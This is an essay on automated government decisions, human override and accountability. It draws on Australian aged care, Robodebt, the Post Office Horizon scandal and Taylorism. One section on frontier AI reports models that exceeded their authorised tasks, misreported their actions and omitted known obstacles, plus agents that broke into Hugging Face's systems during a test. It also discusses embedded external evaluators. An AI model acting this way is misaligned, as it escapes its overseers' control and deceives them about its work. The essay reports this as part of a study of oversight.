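He criticized how the department built and ran the system. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often people received the wrong one. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as writing that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". That is a serious finding against a public body, but the algorithm could still be right most of the time. One family complained to him that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Her case illustrates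 what a low priority can mean, but it does not show how common such cases are.

The evidence that the tool works is also weak. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the classification rules. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. In any case, testing the questions does not show whether the level assigned from the answers gives people enough care.

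According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications their contracts required. An override is less useful if some of the people who would use it lack the training to recognise a wrong result.

Of Anderson's ten recommendations, the one most relevant to control would change the law so that a delegate could substitute her own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed instead to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and ministers have promised an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year. Escalation moves the power to override the algorithm from the assessor,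 who has met the applicant, to a department official who has not, and it works only if the assessor refers the case.

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill in 2026 to restore the human override. A Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. The petition is partisan, but the bill had evidently not become law by November, when a Senate committee's interim report recommended an immediate change in the law to allow overrides at the point of assessment. This was one of the report's 19 recommendations, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Senators argued that the algorithms often underestimate what people need. Their inquiry heard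 from many people who believed this, but it did not carry out the clinical test that the Ombudsman had left undone.

### The case for a binding result

The department argues in its defence that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. This argument deserves more serious consideration than most of the coverage gave it. If assessors can raise a level, some will do so more readily than others, and an articulate family with a sympathetic assessor will do better than a confused widower who says he is managing. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026. With a fixed budget, a higher level for one applicant means a longer wait for another whom the assessor will never meet. Angelova and colleagues also found that American bail judges did not always improve on an algorithm when they overruled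 it.

However, the bail researchers could compare each decision with what the defendant later did. Nobody has published a comparable measure for aged care, so there is no way to tell whether the algorithm or an assessor who disagrees with it is usually closer to the truth. The budget is also less fixed than the argument assumes. Rebekha Sharkie, a member of the lower house, told parliament that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year. The minister, Sam Rae, said this was because providers could not expand fast enough.

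The algorithm guarantees only that identical answers lead to identical levels. Two assessors may visit the same man and record different answers. One asks whether he can shower alone and records his "yes", while the other notices how he grips the basin and records that he needs help. The algorithm applies the same rules to both sets of answers and gives him two different levels. Removing the override does not fix this inconsistency, which arises before the software starts its calculation, and it may encourage assessors to adjust their answers until the level looks right. If staff had to record and justify each override, the department could at least see it, but it cannot see when an assessor has adjusted an answer.

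Critics sometimes overreach on the same point. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), a statement from a charity for people with motor neurone disease, objects that the tool has placed people with the disease at every level. But the disease gets worse over time, so people at different stages need different amounts of help, and we would expect a good tool to give them different results too. Comparing people at the same stage would be more telling.

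### A discretion that never reached the software

In the aged-care case, the government deliberately removed the override. Parliament did grant an override under the Targeted Compliance Framework, but the officials concerned never noticed it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reconstructs how this happened.

Unemployed Australians on income support must carry out tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Under a framework that began in July 2018, someone who fails to do so without a valid reason collects demerits and can end up in a "penalty zone". In the penalty zone, a person loses one week's payment for a first failure and two weeks' for a second. After a third, the payment is cancelled, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. At 2025 rates, a job seeker with a partner would lose about 1,430 dollars during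 that wait. Even without penalties, the payment left a single person below one common estimate of the poverty line.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) made the scheme's policy and was responsible for its computer system, while Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, made the decisions in the penalty zone. A Services Australia official considered whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the official found no such excuse, she recorded the failure, and the software cancelled the payment at once.

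This matched the law until April 2022, when Parliament changed the rule that the payment "must" be reduced or cancelled in such a case to say that it "may" be. From then on, an official who rejected an excuse also had to decide whether cancellation was an appropriate response. For example, a job seeker who missed a morning appointment but turned up in the afternoon might have no good excuse and still not deserve to lose a month's income. But nobody changed the software, the procedures or the instructions to staff, and officials went on recording failures and the system went on cancelling payments until July 2024.

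In total, 964 people lost their payments this way. Some would presumably have lost them even if an official had considered their circumstances, but nobody can now say how many. The Ombudsman found that the decisions were unlawful because no one had considered the question the law required them to consider.

Strictly speaking, the officials were in the loop, because the software could not cancel anything until one of them had recorded a failure. But they had no way to record that a failure had no excuse and still should not lead to cancellation, and they did not know that the law now allowed that conclusion.

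Two large agencies missed the word "may". DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers understood how far the process was automated, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. Services Australia did ask about the wording in April 2021, while the bill was still a draft, and described a meeting on the subject as "critically important". It let the matter drop after DEWR replied that the change was meant to support existing practice. DEWR still gave this explanation in 2025. The official memorandum that accompanied the bill gives it some support, but the Ombudsman answered that Parliament had enacted a broad discretion, whatever the department had intended.

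Neither agency's quality checks could have found the mistake. Staff tested the software against the department's business rules and sampled decisions for errors, but the rules were out of date, so wrongful cancellations looked correct. Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. The department received draft advice in March 2024, and its head, the Secretary, paused these cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning. In the Ombudsman's view, DEWR had chosen to let job seekers bear the risk in the meantime.

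The 2022 act had also required the Secretary to issue a framework of digital protections, covering matters such as natural justice and transparency. More than three years later she had not issued it, partly because she was waiting for the government's wider plans on automated decisions. The consultants Deloitte reviewed the computer system in 2025 and found it so unstable that they could give no assurance about its decisions. DEWR accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations and began to compensate people, and that December it accepted those of a second report, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

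| Power | Aged-care tool, from November 2025 | Compliance framework, April 2022 to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rule | The government and its health department, under an act of Parliament; the working group only advised | Parliament in law; in practice DEWR, whose software still applied the old rule |
| Override a case | Nobody at the assessment; a reviewer afterwards, if the applicant asks | Services Australia's officials in law; nobody in practice before the payment stopped |
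| Stop the system | The government or Parliament, by changing the rules | The Secretary of DEWR, who used the power ten months after the first warning |
| Answer for the result | The department and its ministers, to the Ombudsman and the Senate | The Secretary, in law; both agencies, to the Ombudsman |

The compliance case does not fit well with Bovens and Zouridis's account, in which discretion moves from the front line to the designers. Here the designers had no discretion either. They built the system in 2018 for a law that left no choice, and a choice introduced later belonged to officials who never heard of it. Someone had the power to stop the system and eventually used it, but the Secretary could not act on an error that her department had no means of seeing. The Ombudsman can only recommend and publish, and the agencies must then decide what to do.

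### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. He started from the ordinary condition that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about how it will behave and can influence it. Makers and operators of traditional machines meet this condition. But a machine that learns keeps changing its behaviour in response to what it encounters, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias argued that it would be unjust to hold either responsible because neither has the necessary control. He concluded that society must either do without such machines or face a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

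People wrote every rule in both Australian systems, and neither system learned from data. An official who had read both the 2022 act and the software's specification could have predicted all 964 cancellations. Any difficulty in naming the person at fault arises because the knowledge was divided between offices. The Ombudsman's remedies suit that problem, and include annual training and a "placemat", a guide for staff on who must consult whom when a law changes.

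The argument is stronger for learned models, but testing weakens it. The hardship agency cannot predict which claimants its 400-tree model will wrongly refuse, but it can estimate how many by testing the model on old claims that somebody has carefully rechecked. If it then uses the model, it has accepted those refusals in advance, much as a manufacturer accepts the known side effects of a drug. Matthias's gap then covers only failures that no reasonable test would have revealed.

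The law can also make someone answerable without settling who is to blame. Australian social security law treats a decision made by a computer program as a decision of the Secretary. A job seeker who has lost a payment unlawfully can therefore seek correction and compensation without having to identify the programmer. The rule is less useful for establishing who should have acted differently, and an organisation that can always pay compensation in the Secretary's name may have little incentive to find out.

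### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, but a light on their panel had misled them. The light showed that the controls had signalled a valve to close, although the valve was stuck open.

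Elish's idea seems to fit aged-care assessors. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* accuses the health department of forbidding assessors to correct the tool's mistakes and then holding them responsible for those mistakes. Monique Ryan, an independent member of Parliament, said the department had "missed the point". Both are critics of the department, and its position has some basis. Assessors do control what goes into the form, and one who wrongly records that a frail man showers unaided has caused the wrong result herself. Elish's idea applies to the remaining cases, in which every answer was accurate and the tool still assigned too low a level. Nobody can know how many there are without the clinical test that is still missing. Until that test is done, the department can attribute any particular bad result to a badly completed form, and an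 assessor who cannot override the tool has no official way to show that she disagreed.

In the compliance case, the front-line officials escaped blame. The Ombudsman criticized the two agencies and their senior staff, and described officials as constrained by the system. So blame does not always fall on the nearest human, at least where an independent investigator can read the internal emails. The 964 job seekers, who had less control than anyone, suffered most of the harm.

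### Meaningful human control

People may still be able to control a system when front-line staff have no override, or have one they cannot use in practice. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers then at Delft University of Technology, addressed this possibility in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where few of the many people who demanded it defined it. The paper sets two conditions for such control, neither of which requires a person to supervise each decision.

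The first condition, *tracking*, is that the system, including the people and institutions around the software, must respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. If those reasons change, its behaviour should change too. The second condition, *tracing*, is that an outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

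The compliance framework clearly fails both tests. Parliament changed its reasons in April 2022, but the cancellations continued as before. The framework fails the tracing test because the policy staff knew how the automation worked and the lawyers knew that there was a discretion, but apparently nobody knew both. An official could have exposed the failure by entering an invented job seeker who had no excuse but a good case for leniency, and finding that there was no way to keep his payment going.

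The aged-care tool is harder to judge because the people involved have different reasons. The department wants to divide a limited sum by one standard, and as far as anyone can tell, the algorithm responds to that aim. An assessor wants her client to have enough help to wash and eat safely, and the algorithm responds to that aim only as far as the form and scoring rules allow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track the *relevant* reasons, but they leave others to decide which reasons are relevant when officials and clinicians disagree. Most of the Australian dispute is about that question.

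Tracing gives a firmer result. Orange City Life reports that Anderson concluded the department had not understood, and perhaps still did not understand, important parts of the legal scheme it had drawn up. If he is right, the people who set the rule lacked some of the understanding that tracing requires, while the assessors, who could see the rule's effects, had no say in it. Letting assessors override the algorithm would give the power to act to people who know the applicant. They would still need to know the scoring rules well enough to tell an error in the algorithm from a level that is low because the budget is low.

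## Are engineers and technical officials the gatekeepers?

In both Australian systems, some people understood the rules far better than the front-line staff did, because they had specified them or written them into software. Such people may be gatekeepers, meaning that their consent or expertise is needed before a system can be built, used, examined or changed. But being needed for their expertise does not necessarily give them the real power. A minister who wants to change a benefits system, for example, may need an engineer's expertise without needing her agreement.

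### From Weber to Galbraith

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, that bureaucracies rule through knowledge. An elected minister is an amateur compared with trained officials, who increase their advantage by keeping what they know secret. For this reason, Weber wanted parliaments to have the power to question officials and experts. But he did not think being indispensable was enough to make anyone powerful, and pointed out that slaves had not ruled the economies that depended on their work.

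Thorstein Veblen, an American economist, argued in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) that engineers kept modern industry running while its owners held back output to keep prices up. He believed that a strike by a small fraction of the engineers could halt the whole system, and that a "soviet of technicians" might then run production for everyone's benefit. He thought this unlikely to happen soon, because the engineers were loyal employees with little interest in taking over.

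During the Depression, Howard Scott and his followers took the proposal literally. Their Technocracy movement was a national craze in the United States in the winter of 1932–33. The *Technocracy Study Course* (1934) set out a plan to abolish money, put technical experts in charge of North American industry, and distribute its products through certificates measured in energy. The movement never came close to governing. Its plan also had an obvious flaw, because an engineer can calculate how much fuel it takes to heat a house but can't determine by calculation whether pensioners or steelworks should get the fuel first.

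John Kenneth Galbraith, another American economist, thought specialists had already gained power without a revolution. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he argued that designing a car or an aircraft required so many kinds of knowledge that no executive could judge the result alone. Committees of specialists in effect made the decisions, and executives approved them. Galbraith called everyone who contributed such knowledge the "technostructure", including lawyers, planners and sales staff. His account fits a modern agency better than Veblen's does, but it makes a single gatekeeper harder to identify. Galbraith also underestimated the owners, whom he thought managers had displaced. In the 1980s, investors bought up large companies and replaced their managers.

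### The choices inside a model

Whether engineers are in charge or merely needed depends partly on what they decide when they build a system. Suppose the invented hardship agency wants a second model to flag possible frauds for investigation before the agency pays.

The developer first has to decide what the model should predict. "Fraud" could mean a conviction, an overpayment that the agency recovered, or an investigator's note that a claim looked suspicious. Courts convict few claimants, so the developer may use the notes, which are more plentiful. The model would then repeat investigators' habits, as the first model repeated the habits of officials. The developer's choice of past cases also affects the predictions. If investigators spent five years mostly visiting two housing estates, most of the recorded fraud will come from those estates, however much fraud occurred elsewhere.

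Some files will lack information, such as an employer's confirmation of wages. The developer can treat the missing wage as zero, fill in the average for other claimants, or count the gap as a warning sign. Counting it as a warning sign may improve the model's results on old cases, but it will also harm cleaners and fruit pickers whose employers never answer letters.

Finally, someone has to set the cut-off. The model scores each claim, and the agency holds the payment and investigates if the score is above the cut-off. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent and the developer has tried two settings.

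| Result | First setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims caught | 160 | 120 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 40 | 80 |
| Honest claimants wrongly flagged | 490 | 98 |
| Share of flagged claims that are honest | 75% | 45% |
| Share of all claims classified correctly | 94.7% | 98.2% |

An engineer told to make the model as accurate as possible will choose the stricter setting. But accuracy gives equal weight to a missed fraud and a wrongly held payment, and nobody at the agency has said they are equally bad. A model that flagged no one would classify 98 per cent of claims correctly, so by this measure the first setting is worse than having no model.

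An accountant might prefer the first setting. Compared with the stricter one, it catches 40 more frauds and wrongly flags 392 more honest claimants. If each fraud caught saves 2,000 pounds, the extra 40 are worth 80,000. Investigating the 432 extra claims, at perhaps 50 pounds each, costs 21,600. The agency therefore gains 58,400 pounds if it ignores the harm that delay does to honest claimants. That gain is about 149 pounds for each of the 392 wrongly flagged. If waiting six weeks for a winter payment does a family more harm than that, the stricter setting is better.

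The model cannot calculate the value of those six weeks, which depends on what families go without while they wait and how much hardship a government should impose on honest people to catch dishonest ones. Legislatures debate such questions openly when they decide how much proof a criminal conviction needs. Here the answer is one number in a settings file, and project minutes may record the choice as "tuning". The engineer may not want to make policy, but the program needs a number to run, so she has to enter one even if no official asks to see the two columns.

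Coglianese and Lehr were right that people choose the goal of a learning system, but an official who has never seen the alternatives has not really chosen between them. Even an official who does see them depends on the engineer for the list, and a third setting, or better wage data, might have worked better than either option on it. So system designers do have the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis saw passing to them, though they lose much of it once someone senior takes an interest.

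### Horizon and the computer that courts presumed to be right

The Post Office affair in Britain strongly supports the idea of engineers as gatekeepers. Horizon was the accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu supplied for Post Office branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of these branches and had to make good any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted, bringing the cases itself in England and Wales.

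The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that faults in both the original Horizon and its successor, Horizon Online, had produced illusory gains and losses. Williams was satisfied that some Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew this about Horizon Online. Jones (2025), in *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*, quotes his similar finding that senior and junior Post Office staff knew or should have known the original system could make errors.

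City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people faced prosecution, only 50 to 60 escaped conviction, and there were 13 suicides. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the number of convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900. Parliament quashed them by statute in May 2024.

The rules of evidence made those convictions easier to obtain. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, argued that most computer errors are either obvious or the result of bad input. Horizon's errors were often neither obvious nor caused by bad input. After the repeal, courts applied a presumption, described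 in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The Expert Witness Institute (EWI) explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty. The other side then has to prove that it worked. But to show a possible fault, a subpostmaster needed technical records from Fujitsu. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* points out that Fujitsu did not itself prosecute subpostmasters but controlled important evidence on which their prosecutions depended.

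Fujitsu's engineers also vouched for the system. Gareth Jenkins, a senior engineer at the company, gave evidence at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmistress who went to prison while pregnant. In 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. Jenkins told the inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

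Engineers like Jenkins were gatekeepers in the sense that courts could hardly examine Horizon without them. But the Post Office decided whom to prosecute and how firmly to insist that its accounts were right. It also had Clarke's advice for about seven years before the convicted subpostmasters saw it. Courts gave the engineers' word so much weight partly because the presumption gave them little reason to seek another opinion.

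Williams has not yet settled how to divide the blame. BTW Media reports that he said in July 2026 that the remaining five volumes were still being prepared and should appear together. Fujitsu (2025) has apologised for its part in the subpostmasters' suffering and is talking with the government about contributing to compensation.

Reform of the presumption has moved slowly. In January 2025 the ministry asked for evidence on changing the rule for material that software generates, including AI output. It wanted to exclude material that a device merely records. Ministers warned that making prosecutors prove every computer reliable could slow trials, according to National Technology's *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*. That worry is fair if an engineer would have to authenticate each text message, but much less so when a single accounting program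 is the main evidence of a theft. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, replied that reform would also need funding and judicial training. In September 2026 the ministry still listed its call for evidence only as closed. Keir Starmer's government, which had issued it, had left office, and the presumption had apparently not changed.

### Robodebt and the advice that officials did not want

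People did not need an engineer to find the fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015 to 2019, the government used software to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only annual income. If someone did not supply payslips, the software applied what was in effect a rule for missing data, dividing the annual figure by 26 and assuming that the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

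Suppose a woman earns 1,500 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software averages her 19,500 dollars over the whole year, which gives 750 a fortnight. It then counts 750 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, and calculates a debt. The arithmetic takes a minute to check. Automation mattered because it removed the staff who used to check such cases. The process had once produced about 20,000 interventions a year, but by late 2016 it was producing about 20,000 letters a week.

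When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had raised at least 1.76 billion dollars in invalid debts against about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. The commission calculated that the scheme had saved 406 million dollars and cost 971 million, a net loss of 565 million.

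The commission traced the decisive failures to senior officials and ministers. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. In early 2015, officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet said no new legislation was needed and did not mention the averaging. Holmes found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and kept silent. Campbell had called it an oversight. Holmes also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies. When an outside law firm advised in 2018 that averaging was unlawful, officials left the advice in draft, and the scheme continued for another year.

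Junior staff objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to Campbell in 2017 to explain that the debts were wrong. Taylor and the lawyers had the expertise that should have stopped Robodebt, but their superiors did not need their consent. The case is closer to Weber's remark about slaves than to his amateur minister, since the people at the top received good advice and could ignore it. Holmes's commission eventually made the advice public, using the kind of power Weber had wanted parliaments to have.

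### Developers who judge their own models

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, decide for themselves whether a model is fit for release. In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do and did not accurately disclose its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

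OpenAI's judgement evidently had some value, because the company had a great deal of money at stake. On 17 November, though, it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's safety report on the new model and its lighter version, Sol. On most tests of whether they behave as intended, both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Honest reporting was one of the two points on which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that OpenAI was investigating the cause of the omissions.

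The new model may still be a clear improvement on the one OpenAI shelved, since these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can't easily tell, because OpenAI ran the tests and decided what counted as good enough. The hardship agency also chose its own cut-off, but OpenAI earns money from every model that passes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came while OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of 1.25 trillion dollars, and days before its rival Anthropic was due to list its shares. These circumstances gave OpenAI a motive to lower its standard, but they don't prove that it did.

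In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gave a good reason for such access, which is that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose long before any finished model was ready for outsiders to test. Apollo hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

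The companies have kept the promise unevenly. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions in a few fixed categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's approval to publish.

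OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are narrower. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, each for particular questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain the limits on its work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still disclose the refusal.

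Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its programme is useful, but the access it gives is not much like an employee's.

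Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but banks do not choose their examiners. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes how dependence on an invitation can affect even a critical report. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack and stood by their findings, but they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Whether audits can avoid this problem depends mostly on who appoints and pays the auditor.

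### Rulers, employees or a profession

Engineers come closest to being unelected rulers when they make choices that their superiors have not noticed. Examples include the cut-off and the fault that only the supplier's staff know about. Once a superior notices and disagrees, the engineer usually loses. The Robodebt lawyers lost even though the law was on their side. Frederick Taylor's planning office, which told factory workers how to do each task, also answered to the factory's owners.

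Engineers still have some power, however, and some responsibility for how they use it. An engineer who tells a court that a system is reliable has some choice about what else to tell it. A few specialists are also hard enough to replace that they can bargain with their employers. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him, and he was back within days. Veblen had imagined technicians using a strike to remove the bosses, whereas these employees used their leverage to restore one. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Amodei called for slower development after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology. By contrast, a programmer who maintains a benefits system could resign without anyone outside her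 office hearing of it.

This is one reason to treat engineering as a profession whose members have a duty to refuse dangerous work and disclose serious faults. Unlike doctors, most software engineers have no licence that can be revoked for misconduct. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, asks members in its code of ethics to report risks that might result in harm, but people can write software without joining.

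The Horizon and Robodebt scandals suggest that a duty is not enough on its own. English law already required expert witnesses to put the court before the party that called them, but this did not bring Horizon's faults before the jury in Misra's trial. The Robodebt lawyers did their professional duty by giving correct advice, but the department they advised could ignore it.

Someone outside the organisation has to receive the disclosure, and the person making it needs protection. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October 2026 illustrates how hard this can be to arrange. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account and says the employees broke its rules on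 handling sensitive information. Both sides could be describing the same messages, since a company can classify the evidence an evaluator most needs as confidential.

A narrower duty would be easier to enforce than a general duty of conscience. It could require a developer to give the deployer a written list of known faults and a table of results at several cut-offs, and require a named official to sign for the setting chosen. In a criminal case, the defence would receive the list of faults automatically. Subpostmasters would then have had evidence to challenge the presumption, without depending on an engineer to volunteer it. The same paperwork would have done little to stop Robodebt, where senior officials already had the legal advice in writing.

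## How far does the comparison with Taylor's scientific management hold?

When the Australian government made the aged-care algorithm binding, assessors still interviewed applicants but no longer had a say in what the answers meant for funding. American factory workers lost a similar say over their work in the early twentieth century. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an engineer turned consultant, advised factory owners to have an office plan each job instead of the worker. Taylor called this scientific management, later writers called it Taylorism, and critics of workplace software now speak of "digital Taylorism".

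Workers fought Taylor's system with some success, so their methods may be useful against software too. But the comparison fits staff who work under a system, such as the assessors, much better than it fits the people whose claims they handle.

### The stopwatch and the instruction card

Taylor thought employers knew too little about the work they paid for. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he complained that most workmen deliberately worked slowly, largely to stop their employers from learning how fast a job could be done. He timed one man who walked to and from work at three to four miles an hour but slowed to about one mile an hour on arrival. Taylor blamed some of the slow work on laziness but most of it on bad management. A fast worker on a daily wage earned no more than a slow one, and employers were likely to cut piece rates if they saw men earning well on them.

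Taylor got the information through time study. An observer splits a job into small movements, such as lifting a casting and clamping it to a machine. He times skilled workers with a stopwatch as they repeat each movement, drops the movements that serve no purpose, and adds up the best times for the rest. He then adds an allowance for fatigue and delays to get a standard time. Taylor believed that every job had a single best method. Frank Gilbreth, a building contractor who filmed workers' movements, popularised the phrase "one best way" for this idea.

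A planning department wrote the method on an instruction card. A machinist's card might list the tools, the order of the cuts, the machine speed and the minutes allowed, and he earned a bonus if he finished in time. Taylor claimed that companies using such methods paid their workers 30 to 100 per cent more than their neighbours did and still made larger profits. He was open about the change in the worker's position, writing that "in the future the system must be first".

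### Schmidt and the pig iron

Taylor's favourite example came from the Bethlehem steelworks in Pennsylvania, where labourers in 1899 loaded 92-pound bars of pig iron onto railway wagons. Each man loaded an average of about 12.5 tons a day, and Taylor decided that a first-class man could load 47.5. He offered a labourer he called Schmidt $1.85 a day instead of $1.15. According to *The Principles of Scientific Management*, a man with a watch told Schmidt when to lift, when to walk and when to rest, and by half past five Schmidt had loaded all 47.5 tons.

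That is about 1,156 bars, or one every 31 seconds of a ten-hour day. Schmidt's output was 3.8 times the old average and his pay was about 60 per cent higher, so the labour cost of loading a ton fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9. Taylor credited a law of fatigue his team had found, under which a man handling bars of this weight should be carrying one for only 43 per cent of the day.

The historians Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni challenged this account in *Taylor's Pig-Tale* (1974), using the original report by the two men who ran the trial. Selected workers had loaded iron at top speed for a short time, a rate of roughly 75 tons a day. The investigators set the target by subtracting about 40 per cent for rest and delays, not by applying a law of fatigue. Wrege and Hodgetts also worked mainly from primary sources in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations* (2000), and judged the famous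 anecdote to be wrong.

According to American Heritage, some loaders did eventually reach the new standard, so the story is not pure invention, but its claim to be science is much weaker. Taking 40 per cent off 75 tons gave 45 tons, and taking off half would have given 37.5, but nobody had measured which reduction was right for a man who had to work again the next day. Like the cut-off in the hypothetical fraud model, the 40 per cent allowance was a choice about hardship that looked like a technical result.

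### The moulders' strike and the law that followed

The US Army introduced Taylor's methods at Watertown Arsenal, a weapons plant in Massachusetts. On 11 August 1911, moulders in its foundry began a week-long strike over being timed with a stopwatch. In their petition, they called the practice humiliating and "un-American in principle".

A special committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by the former miners' union official William B. Wilson, then held hearings. Taylor told the committee in January 1912 that scientific management was a "mental revolution" in which workers and management would stop quarrelling over the surplus and work to enlarge it. The committee did not recommend legislation at that stage.

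Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, carried out a more thorough inquiry for the federal Commission on Industrial Relations. With one adviser from management and one from the unions, he studied about 35 workplaces. In *Scientific Management and Labor* (1915), he reported that time study depended on judgement throughout. Someone had to choose which worker to time, how many readings to take and how much to allow for fatigue, and these choices varied widely between workplaces. Taylor's supporters objected that many of these firms did not apply the system properly. They may be right, but employees still had to work under the system as their employers ran it.

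In 1915 Congress barred the use of military funds for stopwatch studies of government employees or for bonuses based on those studies. It renewed such bans until 1949. The bans protected workers in arsenals and navy yards but not in private factories, and they did not restrict the planning office itself.

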